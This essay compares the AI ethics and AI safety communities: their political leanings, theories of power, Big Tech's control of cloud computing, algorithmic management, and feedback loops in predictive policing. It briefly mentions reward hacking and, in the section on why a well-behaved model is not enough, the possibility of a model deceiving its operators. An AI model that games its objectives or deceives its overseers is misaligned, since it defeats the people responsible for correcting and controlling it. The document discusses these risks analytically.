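# The political disagreements between AI ethics and AI safety

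## The two communities and the political ideas behind them

AI ethics and AI safety are two communities of researchers and advocates who study the harms of artificial intelligence and how to prevent them. AI ethics centres on discrimination, labour, surveillance and accountability in AI as companies and governments build and use it. AI safety centres on preventing catastrophe from advanced AI, including loss of human control. The two communities have disagreed for years, partly about technology, including how capable AI will become and how soon, and partly about politics, including who holds power over AI, why they hold it, and who should decide what happens next.

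### Origins and concerns

AI safety grew out of the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue its own goals and that people might be unable to stop it. In 2016 machine-learning researchers turned such worries into engineering tasks in the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One task was to prevent "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Another was to supervise systems whose work people cannot fully check.

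Much of AI safety's money and many of its people come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Some effective altruists are longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority because most people who will ever live may live then. Safety researchers work at companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, nonprofits such as the evaluator METR, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Much of their debate takes place on two web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

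AI ethics draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its two main conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), both began in 2018. In the same year, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Such studies, in which researchers test a product already on sale to find out who is affected by its errors, are still typical of the field. Its institutions include university departments, the AI Now Institute in New York, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded in 2021 after her contested departure from Google.

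Both communities use "alignment" to mean getting AI to serve human values. Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that people in safety treat it as a problem of control and people in ethics as one of justice. Neither community is uniform, and many people who worry about AI belong to neither. In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, the journalist McQue (2026) describes the wider argument as one among many competing voices and ideologies rather than a clash between two sides.

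The most visible dispute is over attention. Critics in AI ethics say that talk of extinction draws money, talent and press coverage away from people whom AI already harms. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that the two camps "despise each other", but finds the hostility lopsided, with calls for the other side to step back coming overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Häggström himself sympathizes with AI safety, and the imbalance may be because people who are gaining attention have no need to ask others to step back.

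The little evidence available suggests that attention to AI safety does not crowd out attention to AI ethics. Häggström cites a tally by Grunewald, who found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose in 2023 after two open letters on extinction risk made headlines. He also cites an experiment by Friedrich, in which people who had first read about safety concerns showed more support for tackling ethics problems. The tally can't establish that the letters caused the rise, because too much else changed in 2023. Still, the dispute has continued despite findings like these, which suggests that it is about more than attention.

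### How separate the communities are

Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to measure the distance between the two groups. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to remove papers that used the terms but were about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety terms, pure ethics if it matched only ethics terms, and mixed if it matched both. They classified each author by applying the same rule to all of that person's papers together. They then drew a network linking people who had written a paper together, keeping only the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

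Their headline figure is that 83.1% of collaborations join two people from the same camp. The separate rates for each camp, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, are consistent with that figure only if the calculation leaves out authors with a mixed record, who make up 51% of the network. So among people who publish only on one side, collaboration with the other side is rare, at about one in six collaborations compared with about half if pairing were random. But half of the repeat authors have used the vocabulary of both fields.

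Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few well-connected people. The top 5% of authors appear on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains from safety to ethics. (They refer to 5% of papers in their abstract, but the results concern authors.) However, when they shuffled the labels at random, the top 5% still appeared on 86.4% of the chains. Co-authorship networks have hubs, and these appear on most of the shortest chains between groups however the authors are divided.

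The figures on distance show a similarly mild separation. A safety author and an ethics author are connected within five steps of co-authorship in 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% under random labels. That gap is real, but two ethics authors are connected within five steps in only 15.0% of cases, so ethics researchers are on average harder to reach from one another than from safety researchers.

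The conferences also leave out journals, books and most preprints, which is where a great deal of the political writing on both sides appears.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked instead at content, checking whether papers in one field discuss the ideas of the other. Their 1,775 ethics papers are the proceedings of FAccT and AIES. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they assembled 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper on how directly it engages with the other field and how far it integrates the two.

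95.4% of papers scored low on both counts, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call disengagement. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 place the two sets of concerns side by side without arguing over them, 59 try to combine them while addressing the disagreements, and 32 attack the other field's framing. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to make such attacks (1.48% versus 0.34%), and are also more likely never to mention the other field (75% versus 60%).

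A "disengaged" score probably doesn't indicate a snub in most cases. A paper on how to explain a loan decision gets that score simply by keeping to its subject. The scores are also somewhat unreliable. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated 272 papers themselves, agreement was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 only after they had read the model's reasons and revised some of their judgements.

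The differences in subject matter are more informative. Methods for involving affected people in a system's design appear in the ethics papers but are almost absent from the safety papers. Only safety papers describe what the world might be like after machines match human abilities in every area. Both sets include concerns about weak governance, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that ethics researchers mostly want governance to establish who is liable and accountable, while safety researchers mostly want it to make systems robust and hard to misuse.

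### How their members lean politically

Neither study asked anyone about politics. Surveys have done so, but only on one side of the divide. The research organisation Rethink Priorities regularly surveys effective altruists. Its latest survey, conducted in 2024 with results published in February 2025, had 2,078 respondents. About 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right, while 7.3% called themselves libertarian.

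The left-leaning share had been higher two years earlier, at 76.6% of 3,567 respondents in the *EA Survey 2022*. The fall does not seem to have come from left-wingers quitting the movement after its scandals. Respondents on the left were no more likely than others to drop out of the sample, and of the 228 "left" respondents from 2022 whom the survey team could track, 61 called themselves "centre-left" in 2024. Nobody knows the movement's true make-up, so nobody can say how well the respondents represent it.

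Many AI safety researchers have no tie to effective altruism. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a poll of about 125 alignment researchers by the company AE Studio. Roughly 55% called themselves progressive to some extent, compared with 80% of the roughly 250 effective altruists in a parallel AE Studio poll. Four of the researchers and two of the effective altruists were conservative. The company recruited respondents through forum posts and gave $40 to charity for each one, so they were volunteers, not a random sample.

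Libertarians are a larger presence on LessWrong. In the forum's *2022 Survey Results*, about 165 readers gave their politics. The most common answer was "libertarian" at 33.9%, ahead of "liberal" at 27.3% and "social democratic" at 16.4%.

Comparable data are missing for AI ethics researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh observe that scholars have begun to map the AI safety community but have largely not done the same for AI ethics. AI ethics researchers probably lean left, but this is a guess based on the field's published arguments against corporate power and racism. The surveys of the AI safety community record how people label themselves politically, but not which party they vote for.

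Even so, the figures make it hard to explain the dispute as left against right. Two people can vote for the same candidate, want the same reductions in poverty and racism, and still disagree about whether a safety team inside an AI company restrains the company or only improves its image. They hold different theories of power, meaning accounts of who can get what they want, by what means, and what would change that. Political labels capture some of this difference, but they are too coarse to predict what somebody would do about AI. People on the centre-left are often less critical of capitalism than people on the left, and in 2022, 36.8% of effective altruists placed themselves on the left and 39.8% on the centre-left.

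### What counts as power

The simplest account comes from the American political scientist Robert Dahl. In a 1957 article he proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He measured it as a difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{power of A over B} = P(\text{B does } x \mid \text{A acts}) - P(\text{B does } x \mid \text{A does not act})$$

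If a regulator's letter raises the chance that a company publishes an audit from 10% to 60%, the regulator's power over the company in that matter is 0.5. To find out who ran New Haven, Dahl examined actual decisions on redevelopment, schools and party nominations and noted whose proposals won. Different people won in different areas, so he concluded that no single elite governed the city.

Steven Lukes, a British political theorist, argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that open contests are only the visible part of power. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had already pointed out that people also use power to keep issues from coming to a decision. Lukes added that the most effective power shapes what people want, so that no grievance forms in the first place. One of his examples was Gary, Indiana, a town that depended on U.S. Steel. Neighbouring East Chicago passed a clean-air rule in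 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. U.S. Steel had hardly needed to speak against a rule, so Gary's council had no wins or losses on the issue to count during those years.

A third approach locates power in institutions and ownership. In a well-known version from 1982, the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that governments avoid rules that might discourage investment because jobs and tax revenue depend on it, so business owners don't need to make threats. On this view, power comes with a position, regardless of who holds it or what they intend.

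Suppose a retail chain buys software that ranks job applicants by how closely they resemble employees the chain has promoted. The software marks down people with gaps in their work history, including many mothers and many people who have been ill.

Someone using Dahl's definition would look for a conflict, such as a staff union opposing the purchase of the software and management buying it anyway. Anyone can check that evidence, and there is a clear winner and loser. But applicants who never learn that software rejected them cannot object to it, so an investigator who looks only for objections will miss these applicants.

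An investigator following Lukes would ask why managers debated which product to buy but never whether to rank applicants by machine, whether the seller's contract prevents discussion of the scoring formula, and why rejected applicants blame their own CVs. These questions cover issues that nobody raised, which Dahl's method misses. But the investigator then has to say what applicants would want if they knew more, and critics of Lukes have long asked who is entitled to say that. Some fully informed applicants may prefer the software to a prejudiced manager.

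A structural investigator would start with the facts that applicants need wages, the chain controls the jobs, and its competitors are cutting hiring costs in the same way. Past promotions went to people who could work for years without a break, so a well-meaning manager with the same software would reject mostly the same applicants. This approach explains why the pattern persists when personnel change. It is weaker at explaining choice, because another chain under the same pressures might refuse the software, and the pressures alone cannot account for that difference.

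### From diagnosis to remedy

Much of AI ethics rests on structural critique, which explains harm by lasting social arrangements, such as ownership or racial hierarchy, rather than by individual choices or technical faults. In the hiring case, a structural critic expects little from a corrected formula, because the chain alone would still decide whom to rank and by what measure. Structural critics therefore propose remedies that shift control to other people, such as a union veto over the software, a right for applicants to contest a rejection, or a ban on some uses. Engineers often complain that such proposals do not specify what to change in a model, an objection Roytburg and Miller call the "Scoping Argument". That is true, but a proposal for a union veto is addressed to legislators and does not need that detail.

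A good deal of AI safety, particularly the part close to effective altruism, reasons from aggregative consequentialism. This is the view that the best act or policy is the one with the greatest total good, summed over everyone affected. Where outcomes are uncertain, one weights each by its probability:

$$V = \sum_{s} p_s \sum_{i} w_i(s)$$

Here $p_s$ is the probability of outcome $s$, and $w_i(s)$ is how well person $i$ fares in it. For the hiring software, the sum includes the rejected mothers, but also the applicants whom a human manager would have treated worse and the customers who pay lower prices. We can also use it to compare hiring reforms with other uses of the same effort. A measure that cut the chance of a disaster killing all eight billion people by one in 100,000 would save 80,000 lives in expectation, and few hiring reforms could match that.

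Consequentialist remedies therefore tend to focus on preventing rare catastrophes, provided that somebody can estimate the probabilities, which is very hard for unprecedented events. In this reasoning, who owns the technology and who bears the losses matter only through their effects on people's welfare. A structural critic would say this leaves out the main issue. A consequentialist can answer that a calculation of total welfare already includes any harm that concentrated ownership does.

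Technocracy is rule by specialists whose authority comes from their knowledge rather than from being chosen by the people affected. A technocratic remedy for the hiring software would be an expert agency that tests such products and licenses the ones that pass. Technocracy is a view about who should decide, while consequentialism is a view about what makes a decision good, so a person can hold either without the other. A consequentialist might trust a public vote to find the greatest total good, and a structural critic might want expert auditors with the power to enter company premises. In practice the two views often go together, because adding up the possible harms from unfamiliar dangers takes expertise. The structural critic's objection to the licensing agency would begin with where its staff worked before, who paid for their research, and whether they expect to return to their old employers.

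## The view that AI concentrates corporate power

The best-known structural critique of AI starts from who owns the computers AI runs on. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, argues that AI is above all a means of concentrating power in Big Tech, chiefly Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. These companies supply what developers need to build AI and control the main ways of selling it, so they gain power from almost any success in AI, whoever achieves it. The report treats OpenAI and Anthropic as part of this arrangement, because Microsoft backs OpenAI, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic.

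Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now who is now president of the messaging service Signal, had made the core of the argument in a 2021 essay, *The Steep Cost of Capture*. Histories of modern AI often begin in 2012, when a program called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Whittaker pointed out that its methods were old, and that the new ingredients were large amounts of data and computing power. Companies that had already gathered both through their advertising and cloud businesses could exploit the discovery best, and their success drew researchers toward methods that only such companies could afford. (AlexNet itself came from three people at the University of Toronto with two gaming graphics cards. Google hired them the following year.)

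"Capture" in her title means bending research, advocacy or regulation toward the interests of the industry it should be checking. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models had risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. University researchers can still criticise such models, but they often need a company's computers or permission to examine them.

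Kate Crawford, who founded AI Now with Whittaker, looked further down the supply chain in *Atlas of AI* (2021). She visited a lithium mine in Nevada and an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, and described AI as an extractive industry that takes minerals from the ground, labor from low-paid workers and data from everyone. She argues that because AI is so expensive to build, the people who can pay for it will want it to serve their interests, so the systems tend to strengthen those who were already powerful.

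### How the cloud companies gain

The most detailed evidence comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In January 2024 it ordered five companies to hand over information on three partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), quotes internal company documents that the public had never seen. Staff blacked out many details, and the report is not a formal economic analysis.

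Computing is the main expense in building a frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that the cost would reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Few companies own enough specialised chips to train these models, and Amazon and Google design some chips that developers can only rent. A start-up that wants to build a frontier model therefore needs a partner with data centres as well as money.

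The cloud companies offer both, and much of the money comes back to them. The FTC staff collected these publicly reported sums:

| Partnership | Investment in the developer | Developer's commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment tied to the latest $4 billion invested |
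| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

FTC staff call this "circular spending". Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had promised to spend more than that on Google's cloud. Google would get its money back as sales and keep its shares. Google has to build and power the machines, so the sales are not all profit, but the machines also limit its risk. One cloud company wrote in an internal document that if its partner ran out of money, it could rent the equipment to somebody else or use it itself. One company has said publicly that separate teams handled the investment and the cloud contract, but the documents led FTC staff to think that several of the companies saw the two as linked.

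The contracts can also give the investor some control over the developer's business. In at least one partnership, the models on the partner's cloud had to match those the developer sold directly, so the developer could not release a new model on its own first. One cloud company could see its partner's weekly revenue, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Switching cloud providers is also slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and its public code suggests that the move was still under way 17 months later.

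A developer also has to reach customers. Microsoft can put a model into its office software and Google can put one into search, products that already have enormous audiences. In *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, a chapter of the AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, Brennan and colleagues argue that this advantage grows as models become cheaper and more alike. They cite a day in January 2025 when the chipmaker Nvidia's share price fell nearly 17% on news of a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, while shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors seemed to expect cheap models to help the companies that control access to customers.

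*How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) describes how the German translation firm DeepL tried to stay independent. It built its own models, ran them on its own servers and advertised this to customers who cared about privacy. In April 2026 it told paying customers that it would start using Amazon's cloud as well. Kaltheuner and Saari, who both work with AI Now, explain that multinational customers wanted the same fast service everywhere, and that businesses already on Amazon's marketplace could now add DeepL easily. They see this as a structural pull and reject the conclusion that Amazon simply had the better product, although DeepL's reasons fit that explanation too.

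Smaller start-ups have less bargaining power. In 2023 one cloud company wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing power. Another internal document described how a few large customers with steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of scarce chips.

Governments depend on the same suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled more than two-thirds of Europe's cloud market in 2025, according to the EUISS, the European Union's security research institute. *AI First* (Yau, Haugen and colleagues, 2026), a report for the progressive Climate and Community Institute, describes a "corporate takeover of state capacity" in the United States. The phrase refers to federal officials buying AI for the military and for surveillance, weakening environmental rules for data centres, and taxing the companies so lightly that Microsoft,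 Meta and Google's parent Alphabet avoided $50 billion in tax in 2025. This resembles Lindblom's argument that governments court investment without any need for threats. "Takeover" seems too strong, because by the report's own count, local opposition helped to block or stall 48 data-centre projects worth $156 billion that year.

### Power inside the workplace

Brennan and colleagues write that AI is "predominantly used on us, not by us". The workplace use they have in mind is algorithmic management, in which software assigns tasks, measures performance and sometimes starts disciplinary action.

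A lawyer for Amazon described the system for tracking productivity at its Baltimore warehouse in a letter to the US labour board, which The Verge published in 2019. Scanners recorded each worker's pace and the gaps between scans. When someone fell short, the software generated a warning, and eventually a dismissal, without input from a supervisor. Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers there for low productivity in roughly a year. The company responded that it did not dismiss people automatically and that supervisors could override the software.

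The scanners shifted power even if a manager reviewed every case. A supervisor cannot time every worker all day, so without scanners workers keep some control over their pace. With scanners, they have to explain each gap afterwards, against a target they had no part in setting. None of this requires advanced AI, but Brennan and colleagues argue that newer systems will follow the same pattern because the same employers will buy them for the same reasons.

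Scheduling software shifts the risk of slow business from employers to workers. A shop that can forecast customer numbers by the half-hour can call staff in for busy periods and send them home afterwards, which saves the shop wages but means staff lose pay when business is slow.

Deskilling happens when know-how passes from workers into a system that their employer controls. Brennan and colleagues think this is happening to software engineers whose employers press them to use coding assistants. Evidence from another occupation is more mixed. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15%. The least experienced agents improved by about 30%, and the best barely improved. But the assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations,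 and their experience was now easier to replace. Whether workers benefit depends on their bargaining power, which the assistant may reduce.

### Why a well-behaved model is not enough

A model running the Baltimore warehouse could pass every safety test, never deceiving its operators, resisting hackers and shutting down on request. If managers asked it to raise output at the lowest cost in wages, it would probably do so better than the old software did, and the workers would be worse off. Structural critics find safety too narrow a goal because a model can do exactly what its owner wants, and the owner may want something that harms other people.

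Brennan and colleagues say that we should ask whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful. In *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) applies the same reasoning to two letters from within the AI industry, and argues that they point toward the same future even though they seem to contradict each other.

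Some critics also suspect that safety claims work as advertising. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos, that was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, and withheld it from general release. In remarks collected in the AI Now Institute's *Related Press*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, called this a "strategic announcement" and objected that the restriction kept independent experts from checking the company's claims. The UK AI Security Institute did test the model, which was the first to beat the agency's small simulated company network, so the hacking ability was real. Khlaaf's complaint about access still has force, because Anthropic decided who could examine the model.

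According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" in November 2026 and pointed to established risk assessment methods.

However, the critique overlooks the possibility that a model might deceive its operators, whether they answer to shareholders or to voters. Moving the model from Microsoft to a public laboratory would give it new operators but would not make it follow their orders. Anyone who thinks such failures are possible therefore needs technical safety work as well as a change of ownership. Brennan and colleagues largely avoid this problem by treating artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches human ability in all areas, as a myth that benefits the companies. That position has become harder to defend as models have improved.

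### How much competition there is

The strongest models on sale come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and two of those companies did not exist in 2014. Google had vast amounts of data, its own chips and many of the best researchers, but it still had to try to catch up with ChatGPT. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that AI may be the most significant challenge to Big Tech since it became dominant. Ferguson, then a Republican member of the FTC and soon afterwards its chairman, voted to publish the staff report but dissented from its section on possible effects, which he considered speculation based on only three partnerships. The passages about start-ups and scarce chips come from that section, but his objection hardly applies to them because they are the companies' own words.

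In September 2025, a US judge who had found Google to be an illegal monopolist in search refused to order the sale of its Chrome browser. He took the new competition from generative AI seriously and wrote that the technology had changed the course of the case. The AI Now Institute responded that the court had misread the AI market.

According to Stanford University's AI Index, the price of using a model as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (words or pieces of words) between November 2022 and October 2024. Technical progress explains much of this drop, but a monopolist could have kept more of the saving for itself.

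Customers can also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of these trailed the best models overall by about three months on average, and in late 2026 the gap is still a matter of months. Kaltheuner and Saari wrote in June 2026 that the Chinese models DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen had caught up with the frontier tier, although the most capable models remained proprietary.

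Even the cloud market looks less concentrated than one might expect. Economists often use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all companies' market shares in per cent:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

US regulators measure a market's concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated. In late 2025 the research firm Synergy put Amazon at 29% of world spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft at 20% and Google at 13%. Those three contribute $29^2 + 20^2 + 13^2 = 1{,}410$. The other firms each have about 4% or less and together add roughly 150 at most, so the total stays below 1,800.

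But the index covers one market at a time, and much of Big Tech's power comes from holding positions in several. Google designs chips, rents out computers, builds its own models, owns part of Anthropic and controls the leading search engine. If Anthropic takes customers from Google's models, Google loses sales but gains as a shareholder in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing. Falling model prices have not put investors off, either. Yau and colleagues cite a J.P. Morgan estimate from January 2026 that Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the chip companies they rely on had grown in market value from $3 trillion to $18 trillion in a few years.

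Open-weight models also weaken the developers' position more than the cloud companies'. The models are free, but the largest ones need expensive dedicated chips. Kaltheuner and Saari found that Europe's main cloud providers mostly offered older or compressed versions. The largest model offered by the German provider IONOS had last led the field in mid-2024. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can use idle chips themselves, while a newcomer has to buy chips before knowing whether customers will come.

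Brennan and colleagues go further and argue that the cloud companies win either way. If computing stays scarce, they control the supply, and if it becomes cheap, people use more of it. That claim is hard to test, but one reasonable test is whether developers can change suppliers. The evidence on this has moved against the strongest version of the view, since OpenAI is no longer tied exclusively to Microsoft's cloud and has turned to Oracle as well. The AI Now Institute itself now describes such relationships as mutual dependence, though in 2025 OpenAI was still paying Microsoft more than $1 billion a year for services and owed it 20% of revenue. Brennan and colleagues' 2025 claim that AI had little market demand has not held up, but their argument about power does not depend on it, because companies can charge more for something in high demand.

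The better reply to the evidence of competition is that companies compete for the people who pay them. When several sellers of hiring software compete for a retail chain's business, the chain gets a lower price, but rejected applicants get no more say than before. Cheaper software may even lead more employers to rank people by machine. A few large companies can compete fiercely and still, between them, decide how hiring or warehouse work is done.

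This reply is weaker where people use AI themselves. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, and they can switch to a rival in minutes. "Used on us, not by us" fairly describes hiring software and warehouse scanners, but not most chatbots. AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, may blur the distinction. In *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, published in November 2026, the Open Markets Institute warned that agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight has chosen to use AI, but the agent's owner may decide which airlines it compares.

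## The view that AI extends racial and colonial domination

The concentration of corporate power does not explain why so many of AI's harms fall on people of colour. Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton University, gives one of the most influential explanations. Her book *Race After Technology* (2019) argues that automation can hide, speed up and deepen discrimination while appearing neutral, or even benevolent, compared with the open racism of earlier times. She calls this the "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow laws that enforced segregation in the American South.

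AI can produce racial inequality without anyone intending it. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented a clear case in a program that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The program predicted what each patient would cost, without using race, and treated high cost as a sign of need. Health systems had been spending less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Black patients made up 17.7% of those it picked for extra help, and the researchers calculated that the share would be 46.5% without the bias.

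Benjamin's argument has roots in the history of surveillance. Browne's *Dark Matters* (2015) connects modern surveillance to the methods slaveholders and colonial governments used to track Black people, including branding and runaway notices. In an interview with Claudia Garcia-Rojas, Browne discussed the lantern laws of 18th-century New York, which required enslaved people to carry a light after dark unless a white person was with them. Identification could also help the person identified. *Digital Dark Matters*, Greene's review of the book, describes how the British military listed about 3,000 formerly enslaved people leaving New York in 1783, and how people lobbied to be listed because it meant passage out.

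Browne shows that American authorities used identification to control Black people long before computers existed. Whether a particular program does the same today depends on how it works and how people use it. Researchers have studied this question most closely in policing.

### How police records can mislead a program

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where police should patrol. Suppose two districts, Northside and Southside, have the same amount of crime. Police have patrolled Northside slightly more, so their database holds 60 incidents from Northside and 50 from Southside. Each day the software sends the only patrol car to the district with more records. The officers have a 20% chance of finding a crime in either district, and they record only what they find.

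| | Northside records | Southside records | Northside's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 50 | 55% |
| After 100 days | 80 | 50 | 62% |
| After 365 days | 133 | 50 | 73% |
| After 1,000 days | 260 | 50 | 84% |

After a year, the records suggest that Northside has nearly three times as much crime as Southside. The car has never gone to Southside, so the police have not collected the evidence that would correct the mistake.

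The best-known program of this kind, PredPol, used a formula borrowed from the study of earthquake aftershocks:

$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\omega e^{-\omega(t - t_i)}$$

Here $\lambda_r(t)$ is the predicted rate of incidents in area $r$ at time $t$, and $\mu_r$ is the area's background rate. Each past incident, at time $t_i$, raises the prediction by an amount that depends on $\theta$ and fades at a speed set by $\omega$. The formula does not include race, but it counts only incidents that the police recorded.

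In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this algorithm on drug crimes that police in Oakland, California, had recorded in 2010 and 2011. The algorithm would have sent police almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighbourhoods. Lum and Isaac then estimated from a health survey and census data that drug users were spread much more widely across the city. Lum summarised the work that year in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, published by the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group.

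The study was a simulation. Motherboard's *Minority Retort* recounts that Oakland's police considered PredPol and turned it down. PredPol also did not offer predictions of drug crime. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that she and Isaac had chosen drugs because health surveys offer an independent check on police records. She added that the same problem would affect any program trained on skewed records. That seems right, but it doesn't show how skewed the records of other crimes are.

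In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) mathematically analysed a less extreme rule, under which each district gets patrols in proportion to its records. They modelled this as an urn with a red ball for each record in one district and a black ball for each record in the other. The colour of the ball drawn decides which district the officer visits. The ball then goes back in, with another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime.

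If the districts have equal crime, the red share settles at a value that depends on luck and the starting records. With six red balls and five black at the start, the share has a 95% chance of settling between 26% and 81%. The program doesn't correct itself toward an even split, though on average the starting bias doesn't grow either. But if officers find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the second district eventually gets all the patrols.

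The busier district can take a very long time to dominate the records. If each district starts with 100 records, the busier one would need trillions of incidents to reach 90% of the total. The process is much faster when crime rates differ more and the program discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with the two Oakland districts that had the most recorded drug crime. The busier one had about 57% of the pair's estimated drug use, but within 1,000 simulated days it received nearly all the patrols.

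Reports from the public weaken the loop because people can call the police from districts that officers don't visit. When reports count for half of the data, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of patrols, close to its share of drug use. But this assumes that people everywhere are equally likely to report a crime, and Lum points out that reporting varies between neighbourhoods.

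The researchers also proposed that if police spend 90% of their time in one of two districts, the program should ignore 90% of the incidents they find there and only 10% of those they find in the other. This removed the distortion in their simulations. This correction would not help if officers arrest people in one district for things they overlook in another, because the records would already be wrong.

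### What happened in real use

The best evidence in PredPol's favour comes from an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of twenty small areas to patrol. A random draw decided whether the map came from the algorithm or a police analyst, and the officers did not know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference between the two kinds of map in the racial make-up of the people arrested. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's areas as inside the analysts', but the algorithm's areas also had more crime.

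Brantingham and Mohler had helped found PredPol, although random assignment made it harder for their interests to shape the result. The program in the experiment used reports of burglary and car theft, so the feedback loop was probably weak. The experiment also compared the program with human analysts, who may have been sending officers to the same neighbourhoods for years. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show whether the arrests themselves were biased, and they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

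The news organisation The Markup (2021) later analysed PredPol's predictions for real police departments and found that they disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. PredPol replied that its algorithm did not use data on race, which is the kind of defence Benjamin warns about. Both studies could be right if the software copied an unequal pattern of policing without making it worse.

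Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. That year journalists checked 23,631 of its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a crime later reported.

### Dismantling the system or repairing it

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group in the Skid Row neighbourhood of Los Angeles, fought PredPol and an LAPD programme called LASER for years. Under LASER, police gave people risk scores and watched those who scored highest. The coalition's *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform* reports that one fifth of the people whom police labelled "chronic offenders" had no previous arrests or contact with the police. Nearly half of those targeted were Black, in a city where Black people are less than a tenth of the population. LASER ended in 2019, which the coalition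 credits to its own organising. PredPol ended a year later, which the LAPD attributed to pandemic budget cuts.

The coalition wants to abolish such systems, drawing on a wider carceral critique that treats policing, prisons, border control and related surveillance as one system that controls people without making them safe. On this view, a fairer algorithm makes the system easier to defend. The coalition points out that PredPol began marketing itself as a tool for police accountability, and that a law professor suggested another seller offer much the same product, "just pitched differently".

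In *Nature* in 2020, Pratyusha Kalluri, an AI researcher at Stanford, urged people to ask how AI shifts power rather than whether it is good or fair. Applied to LASER, her question is what police could do to people with high scores and what those people could do in return. More accurate scoring would not have changed the fact that police could seek out and stop these people, who often had no way to find out that they had a score.

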